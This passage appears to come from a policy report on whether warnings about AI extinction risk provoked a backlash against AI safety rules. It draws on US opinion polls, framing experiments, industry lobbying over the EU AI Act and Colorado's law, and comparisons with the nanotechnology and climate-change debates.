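The best series for this purpose comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has used the same wording since 2021. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers so that this does not affect the results. The percentages below are from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

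| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew's latest survey, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. Concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. Pew's surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of safety advocates' public warnings, but they do show that Americans did not respond to the warnings by becoming less worried about AI.

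Although the total stayed steady, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent. The views of people over 65 hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a reaction against alarming warnings explains the fall among those aged 50 to 64.

In a shorter series of surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. This is the only one of the main series in which worry clearly fell after the public turn. But worry rose again while advocates were still issuing warnings, so the warnings don't explain the fall very well. People may have relaxed as they got used to chatbots and then found new reasons to worry.

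Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The share who answered "more harm" rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The "more good" share fell by four points and the undecided share by seven, so people making up their minds probably account for much of the change.

Pollsters also ask whether AI is developing too fast, but their results are easy to misread as a trend. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 percent of Americans thought so, and in July YouGov found 63 percent. The May answers add up to 100 percent and the July answers to 89, evidently because the July poll let people say they were not sure. Among people who gave an opinion in July, the share was again 71 percent. An AP-NORC poll in October found 64 percent, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing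 too fast* (2026).

### The gap between the parties

A backlash in one party could also leave the totals stable if the other party moved the opposite way. In 2023, Pew found that 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the shares were nearly equal by June 2025, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, in a survey of 5,023 adults. Each group includes independents who lean toward that party.

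The change among Republicans roughly fits the early stages of a partisan backlash, since they became less worried after advocates went public. But their worry fell only to the same level as Democrats', and Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys.

Some 2026 polls suggest that Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, reversing an earlier gap. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The parties have also switched places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI effectively and companies to develop it responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, which compares answers from 2024 and February 2026.

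| Percentage who agree | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46 | 59 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Same question | June 2025 | 51 | 50 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54 | 70 | Pew Research Center |
| Same question | February 2026 | 74 | 61 | Pew Research Center |
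| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | Pew Research Center |
| Same question | February 2026 | 65 | 53 | Pew Research Center |
| AI is moving too fast | May 2026 | 77 | 68 | YouGov |
| AI is advancing too quickly | July 2026 | 68 | 56 | YouGov |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53 | 29 | YouGov |

The change in views of government is weak evidence of what people think about AI, because people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Someone who doubts that Trump's officials can regulate AI may still want strict rules. The more interesting change is in views of AI companies, which were nearly identical across the parties in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, and 12 points apart by early 2026. In between, Republican leaders sided with the companies against the states, and other Republicans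 may have followed them.

That reading has problems. Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group, though they remained the most trusting. They may have gained trust after Trump's election and then lost some of it. The YouGov questions also differ in wording, which may explain most of the gap's growth from 9 to 24 points over the summer, since "very serious" is a stronger judgment than "too fast". Results by party for Pew's question about concern would settle the matter, but Pew published its June 2026 results by age and not by party.

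Members of Congress are less divided than these figures might suggest. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that used votes and public statements to rate every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security but differed on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide disagreement within a party, such as the Republican dispute over the moratorium on state laws. Still, if elites led a backlash against safety rules, those elites were mainly in the White House and the industry, and most Republican legislators had not joined them by late 2026.

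### Support for safety rules

Worry about AI is only indirect evidence of support for regulating it, and most polls on regulation are one-time surveys with different wording. Pew Research Center's *Democrats and Republicans alike are more concerned about insufficient government regulation* (2023) found that members of both parties worried more that the government would regulate chatbots too little than too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

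In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development, Kalkar and colleagues report. Without an earlier poll for comparison, nobody can tell whether this support had risen or fallen since 2023. But even if every American had favored such standards in 2023, support would have fallen by only 14 points, so a mass backlash is unlikely to have occurred.

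The 86 percent probably overstates how much of this support would last through a real campaign. People readily agree with "safety standards", and survey respondents lose nothing by accepting a delay in AI development. The question also left out the opponents' best arguments, such as competition with China. Americans also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In Fox News polls, 39 percent were confident in federal regulation of AI in 2023 and 36 percent in January 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as growing doubt, but a three-point change between two polls could easily be chance.

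### The 2026 exit poll

In the exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Other polls suggested the subject mattered little. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports remarks by Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal and found after the election that 1 percent of respondents chose AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option.

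These results are compatible because the exit poll let voters name several major factors, whereas the other two polls made them choose one. Someone who voted mainly because of grocery prices could still have been among the 56 percent in the exit poll, but would not have been counted in the smaller figures. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator could conclude that regulating AI would be popular but that few voters would punish anyone for failing to do it.

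The exit poll item is poor evidence about AI safety in any case, because it seems to have been mostly about AI data centers. Both Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it that way. CBS News adds that big majorities of voters opposed having a data center in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were opposed too.

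In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community. The most common reasons included electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. In another poll that RealClearPolling cites, 29 percent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent chose blackouts and 21 percent chose job losses.

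Many more people express concern about jobs when surveys don't make them choose a single worry. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup found that 79 percent expected this over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

These worries would lead to different laws. A utility could lower electricity prices by building more power plants, but that wouldn't stop a data center's customers from training a dangerous model. A company could pass every audit for catastrophic risk and still sell AI that replaces half of its customers' accountants. People who fear for their jobs might support an audit law because they distrust AI companies in general, but that support may not last if the law does nothing for workers. So the polls show plenty of hostility to the AI industry, but much less about how people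 view the risk of extinction.

They also offer little evidence that warnings turned people against those who gave them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke alongside Buchanan, thought AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced voters' existing anxieties. If he is right, the warnings made people more suspicious of the technology and of the companies whose leaders issued them.

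### Experiments with warnings

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who did not see it. Surveys over time lack this comparison group because everyone lived through the same news.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the charge by AI-ethics critics that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

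The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, in which each person has a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time, so attention to one risk can still displace attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a few headlines during a survey, whereas people outside the survey see such warnings for years, along with replies mocking them.

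On average, the warnings about catastrophe moved readers in the intended direction and did not backfire by leading them to dismiss the danger. But the experiments did not test whether readers came to dislike safety advocates or oppose any particular rule.

A second group, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings are a poor way to build support, and recommended that advocates talk about jobs and children instead. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank the messages fairly precisely.

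Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall but ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures which messages people prefer, so one message has to rank last even if all of them are persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message, and they did not measure support for any rule before and after. Their results therefore can't show that warnings about extinction reduce support for regulation, or even that such warnings fail to increase it. They also did not record whether anyone signed a petition or called a representative, though their advice is meant to mobilize people. Their focus groups give a reason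 to doubt that it would, because participants cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Their explanation for the result is also uncertain. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers remote from their own lives. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and those messages did better. Remoteness fits the ranking better, since most people have seen pictures of what such weapons can do.

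Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the worst risks. This is the most important step in their strategy, and nobody has tested it. It depends on whether a parent alarmed by a story about chatbots would go on to support audits of frontier models. Anton Leicht fears that this step would fail because other causes would capture an AI safety movement. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's worries and drew a narrower conclusion, about those worries alone.

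Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Search data is a crude measure of interest, but it suggests that there was no mass backlash because most people were not paying enough attention to the warnings to resent them.

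Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how opponents' messages affect support for AI safety rules, whether those messages are industry ads, the word "doomer", or statements by party leaders. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes the closest evidence, a February 2026 Politico poll in which people's views of data center projects swung when the poll associated the projects with Trump. This suggests that party leaders can move opinion on AI, but a data center is a local building with visible drawbacks, and people may react differently to a rule about audits.

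### A model for the missing study

Research on gay rights includes a kind of study that is missing from research on AI. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes, Incantalupo and colleagues, 2016) tested a long-standing warning from politicians and scholars that court victories for gay couples would turn the public against them. The study used online experiments on marriage equality and natural experiments, in which a real event takes the place of random assignment by researchers, and checked the results against large surveys.

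They found no evidence of a backlash in public opinion, even among people with psychological traits that might make them lash out and groups that already tended to dislike gay people. Gay rights did meet organized opposition, which their 2021 book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, attributes to leaders, especially religious conservatives, who had their own reasons to mobilize followers and did not need a change in public opinion to start. An observer could easily mistake their campaigns for a spontaneous public reaction.

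This result may not apply to AI. Most Americans had held views about homosexuality for years, and settled views are hard to change in either direction. Views about AI regulation are newer and probably weaker, so both a warning and a party leader's reply might change them more.

A similar study of AI warnings could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit a large national sample and randomly assign each person a short news story. One story has nothing to do with AI. Another reports an extinction warning that proposes no policy. Two more describe the same safety bill, which its sponsor justifies by the risk of extinction in one version and by fraud and hacking in the other.
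2. Half of the people in each AI group also read a reply from opponents. Some replies call the advocates "doomers", some resemble an industry ad about China and startups, and some quote a leader of one party.
3. Everyone then answers questions about specific rules, such as mandatory audits or a power to block dangerous models, and about how they feel toward safety advocates. They also get a chance to sign a real petition for or against a bill.
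4. The researchers repeat the questions a month later, since many effects of a single story fade.

If people who read only the extinction warning supported the rules less than people who read the unrelated story, that would be evidence of a mass backlash. If support fell about equally for both versions of the bill, the bill's terms would be the more likely cause. If support fell only among people who read an opponent's reply, particularly one from a leader of their own party, the backlash would be elite-led.

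If half of the public supports a rule, the study would need about 2,450 people in each group it compares to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point drop in support. Detecting a four-point difference between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions would take about four times as many, or 9,800 per group, because each party makes up only part of the sample and the comparison combines the error in both estimates. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would usually miss an effect of this size, so a small experiment that found no backlash would be weak evidence that there was none.

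A natural experiment would be cheaper. Several firms survey new people every week and could ask the same questions about AI rules each time. When a prominent warning came out unexpectedly, researchers could compare people interviewed just before it with those interviewed just after. This works only if no other big AI story breaks in the same days, and few weeks in 2026 passed without one.

Neither a survey nor an experiment would settle what provoked the organized opposition, because its funders are too few and too unusual to appear in a national sample. Even if a survey showed that ten thousand ordinary Americans reacted calmly to warnings about AI, Marc Andreessen could still have written his essays in response to those warnings.

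## Comparisons with other laws and other technologies

Nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the pause letter, so the evidence has to come from comparisons with other laws and technologies. AI companies have fought laws whose sponsors hardly mentioned extinction, and critics of other technologies have also raised alarms. If publicity about catastrophe is what provokes opposition, those laws should have passed fairly quietly, and the alarms about other technologies should have drawn strong opposition.

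### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to protect people's safety and basic rights. Its strictest requirements, including transparency and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. In 2022, European lawmakers considered classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk regardless of how customers used them.

OpenAI objected to parts of the EU's proposed AI regulation months before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on European Commission records that Time had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI opposed an amendment covering systems whose text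 or images people could mistake for human work, and it wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the regulation's duties should fall on whoever applied AI to a risky purpose, rather than on the company that built the model.

The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI most of what it wanted. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", large models that other products are built on, and OpenAI supported this category. The records can't prove that OpenAI's arguments caused the changes, because two much larger companies wanted nearly the same thing. Some of OpenAI's requests were sensible, such as permission to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting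 for a long official assessment.

These dates support the postponement account more than almost anything in the American record. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were trying to narrow a binding rule before the pause letter and the extinction statement, and OpenAI began before most people had heard of any of its products. OpenAI also worked quietly, as Pepper Culpepper would expect, and its role became public only because a journalist requested the files.

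A more open fight came in November 2023. Spain, which was chairing the negotiations among EU governments, had proposed basic transparency duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for those used at scale, according to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. Arthur Mensch, head of the French startup Mistral, replied that nobody can regulate "an engine devoid of usage". In remarks that Willison (2023) reproduced, he said that governments ban malware, not the programming language it is written in.

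Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha pressed their governments to relax the proposal. Germany, France and Italy (2023) then circulated an informal paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Companies would publish technical sheets on each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that companies would face no penalties at first.

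A code that nobody enforces isn't really mandatory. But the three governments made a serious argument that the danger lies in how people use a model. Gavin Newsom made much the same argument when he vetoed SB 1047.

The November fight is a weaker control than OpenAI's lobbying in 2022, because safety advocates had been asking for rules on powerful models since the spring and Britain's AI Safety Summit had just taken place. Their warnings may have influenced both the proposal and the reaction. National ambition is at least as good an explanation, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among the few European companies trying to compete with the American laboratories. The law that negotiators agreed on in December still contained testing and transparency requirements. In May 2026 EU institutions agreed to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and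 Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Spending is a poor way to compare this fight with the American ones, because a company has little need to fund a super PAC when its government argues on its behalf. The tone was milder than in the American fights. OpenAI's paper and the three governments' paper both read like technical comments on a draft, while the startup founders who opposed SB 1047 warned that developers could go to jail.

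### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado is a closer match for SB 1047 because its legislature acted in the same country and year. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or an education. It required developers of these systems, and companies that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law also required yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A typical concern was screening software that rejects qualified applicants because of their race or age, and the law did not address extinction risk.

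Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lawmakers later moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the suit, according to Enterprise DNA. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* mentions "significant industry criticism" and reports that the state attorney general promised not to enforce the law that summer.

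On May 14, 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It should take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

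Lawmakers in California and New York likewise dropped a general duty to prevent harm from their safety legislation and kept the disclosure rules. Companies apparently resist such a duty whether the harm is a biased hiring decision or a biological weapon. That fits the postponement account, and it is also compatible with the proposal account, since the terms of a law seem to matter more than the reason for it.

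xAI's part is especially telling. Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and endorsed SB 1047, yet his company went to court over a law on discrimination. Irritation at doomsday warnings can hardly have been the motive.

The Colorado dispute was less public than the fights over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Lawyers' accounts of the rewrite mention industry criticism and pressure from the federal government and Polis, but no large campaign of public letters or attack ads. Part of the difference may be that lobbying in a state capitol leaves few records. Colorado's law also had ideological opponents, including President Trump. Still, accelerationists and venture investors seem to have cared much more about SB 1047, and the postponement account alone doesn't explain why.

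Public uproar is a bad measure of an opposition's strength. The campaign in Colorado was quieter but achieved more, because opponents there got rid of a law the governor had already signed.

Colorado's case is not fully independent of California's. By 2025 companies were campaigning against state AI laws in general, and if SB 1047 helped start that campaign, safety advocates indirectly added to the opposition to Colorado's law. However, Governor Polis's reservations predate most of the public fight in California.

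### Nanotechnology and gray goo

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", machines that would build things by positioning molecules precisely. He expected enormous benefits but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might escape and turn the living world into "gray goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought such fears to a wide audience in Wired magazine in April 2000, the year the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research program.

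Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the program's leading scientific spokesman, replied in Scientific American in September 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", because real fingers are made of atoms and would not fit into so small a space. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their December 2003 exchange, which Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children. According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had yet sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

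Nanotechnology companies also wanted to drop the subject. Salon (2003) described a commercial camp that was courting nervous investors and preferred not to hear about "rampaging nanobots". Federal money went to other kinds of nanotechnology, and a later article in The New Atlantis reported that none had gone to Drexler's kind, not even for the exploratory experiments the National Research Council called for in 2006.

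The dispute over molecular nanotechnology is the best comparison case for the provocation account. No costly rule was pending, yet Drexler's frightening idea was followed by a concerted effort to exclude him. The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley acted because he feared Joy's article would endanger government funding. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is hardly neutral, and Smalley may simply have thought the chemistry was wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* casts doubt on the claim that a lack of grants explains why experiments were not done, so the exclusion may have mattered less than Drexler's supporters believe.

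Even if the Foresight Institute is right, nanotechnology researchers had money at stake. They depended on Congress for their budgets, so public alarm could hurt them without any new law. AI companies raise most of their money from private investors, and the warnings of 2023 did not scare those investors away. The opposition to Drexler also cost little, since it consisted of articles, remarks by a trade group and decisions about grants. Much of it was disagreement rather than counter-mobilization. The response to Stephen Hawking and Musk a decade later was much the same.

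### Climate change

In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming was causing that year's abnormal heat. A year later the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition, the first large American business group to oppose limits on carbon emissions. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, writes that industry was motivated by Hansen's testimony, which it considered "very alarmist", and by the Montreal Protocol, which had just forced chemical companies to cut substances that damage the ozone layer. Within weeks of its founding, the coalition published an estimate of how a proposed 20 percent cut in emissions would affect electricity prices. It grew from 16 members to 79 in two years.

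Alarm and proposed rules arrived almost together, so the coalition's founding suits all three accounts. Later years separate the two. For *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) collected 224 documents about global warming from 14 conservative think tanks:

| Period | Documents | International negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | 1 | Talks on a climate treaty begin |
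| 1992 | 9 | Rio conference; treaty without binding cuts |
| 1993–1995 | 17 | Governments agree in 1995 to negotiate binding cuts |
| 1996 | 31 | Negotiations continue |
| 1997 | 166 | Kyoto conference in December |

News coverage of global warming peaked in 1989 and early 1990, when these think tanks published almost nothing on it. They produced most of their documents seven years later, as binding limits approached. McCright and Dunlap took their sample in 1998 from websites that may have left out older work, so the real increase was probably smaller. But missing files would not explain the small peak in 1992.

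The documents on global warming often read like attacks on AI "doomers". About 18 percent called global warming a myth or scare tactic that environmentalists and bureaucrats had produced, and their phrases included "doomsday crowd" and "prophets of doom". But most of this material appeared just before a treaty, and opponents of a costly rule have good reason to mock the people who want it, so the mockery is poor evidence that the alarm itself provoked anyone.

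The business coalition's spending also tracked the treaty's progress, peaking at just over $2 million in 1997. A sister project launched a $13 million advertising campaign that September. By then the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. When the two groups tried to raise more money after Kyoto, most members thought ratification was already hopeless, and one official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there". Climate scientists were still issuing warnings when the coalition disbanded in 2002, the year after President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty.

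Lobbying followed the same pattern a decade later. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimated that organizations spent no more than $50 million a year lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2006. The figure reached $362 million in 2009, when Congress was considering the Waxman-Markey bill to limit emissions, and fell sharply after 2010. These totals include spending by the bill's supporters. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* calculates that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because companies that expected to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

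A much larger figure, $900 million a year, is also cited but is easy to misuse. According to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*, it is the total income of the groups Brulle studied in earlier work, and they spent much of it on subjects other than climate change.

Political allies mattered too, as countermovement theory predicts. In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) counted three appearances by think-tank fellows at major congressional hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1994, and six in the three years after Republicans won Congress. In 1998 polls, a strong majority of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, so elites led the backlash, not the public.

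The broadest study, *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025), compared more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018. Countries with the strongest commitments to protecting the environment had about a 50 percent chance of having at least one group that opposed climate action, compared with less than 20 percent for countries with the weakest. Countries that earned more from oil were less likely to have such a group. Furuta and Bromley conclude that the groups arise from a cultural reaction to environmental policy more than from economic interest. Bromley told Stanford (2025) that the groups tend to appear after governments adopt such policies.

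If that is right, binding policy provokes opposition even among people with little money at stake. But Furuta and Bromley did not count companies or government agencies, and an oil state whose government already protects the industry has little need for a think tank to do so. They also had to substitute each group's founding year for the year it took up climate change. Of the 51 countries that ever had a group, 25 already had one when they entered the data in 1990, so for those countries the study cannot show whether policy or opposition came first.

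Safety advocates have drawn a different lesson from climate change. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* blames much of the public's polarization on social pressure to share one's neighbors' beliefs, and advises advocates to be humble and not overstate their certainty. This advice may well help with voters, but it probably would have done little to reduce opposition from the Global Climate Coalition, whose members were worried about the price of coal and electricity.

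### The cases side by side

The table splits the European and climate disputes into stages, because publicity and binding proposals did not always rise together.

| Case | Publicity about catastrophe | Binding proposal | Industry's stake | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022 | Low | High-risk duties for general-purpose AI | Compliance costs for companies that build models | Private lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft |
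| EU AI Act, November 2023 | High | Tiered duties for foundation models | European startups' ability to compete | Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments |
| Colorado, 2024–2026 | Low | Duty of care and yearly assessments | Costs for developers and for many ordinary businesses | Industry criticism, a lawsuit and federal pressure |
| Nanotechnology, 2000–2006 | High | None close to passing | Research budgets and investors' confidence | Scientific rebuttals, a trade group and exclusion from grants |
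| Climate, 1988–1991 | High | Bills in Congress; treaty talks | Very large, for energy and heavy industry | A business coalition that grew to 79 members |
| Climate, 1996–1997 | Lower than in 1989 | Kyoto Protocol | Very large | 197 think-tank documents and a $13 million campaign |
| Frontier safety bills, 2024–2026 | High | SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large, for a few developers and their investors | Lobbying, public letters and super PACs |

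Industry organized in every case with a serious binding proposal, including those with little publicity about catastrophe. Nanotechnology is the only case with publicity and no such proposal, and the opposition there spent little. That pattern favors the postponement account, but it rests on four comparisons, three of which are well known because of the opposition they drew. A fair sample would start from every prominent warning and every costly rule, including rules that industry accepted with little complaint, and nobody seems to have assembled one. The AI cases also overlap, since several of the same companies lobbied in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington.

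AI also differs from the older cases because some of the people building it issue the warnings. In 1995 the Global Climate Coalition's scientists told it that nearly all the arguments against human-caused warming were false, but it kept telling the public that the science was uncertain. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by contrast, publicly warned of the risk when they signed the extinction statement. Opponents of climate policy could claim to speak for industry, but opponents of AI safety rules have had to explain why parts of the industry agree with the advocates. They can explain it with charges of hype and regulatory capture, which may be why those charges are so much more prominent in this dispute.

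AI developers who share safety advocates' concerns also help fund their side. Brulle found that utilities, fossil fuel companies and transportation companies spent far more on climate lobbying than environmental groups and renewable energy companies did. In the 2026 elections, however, political committees favoring AI safety slightly outspent the industry's, with help from Anthropic. A comparison with climate policy may therefore make the AI dispute look more one-sided than it is.

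Corporate allies can be temporary. Brulle describes research on companies that belonged to a coalition opposing climate legislation but also joined one supporting it, apparently to guard against a bill they would like even less. Once the threat of a law was gone, they stopped lobbying for one.
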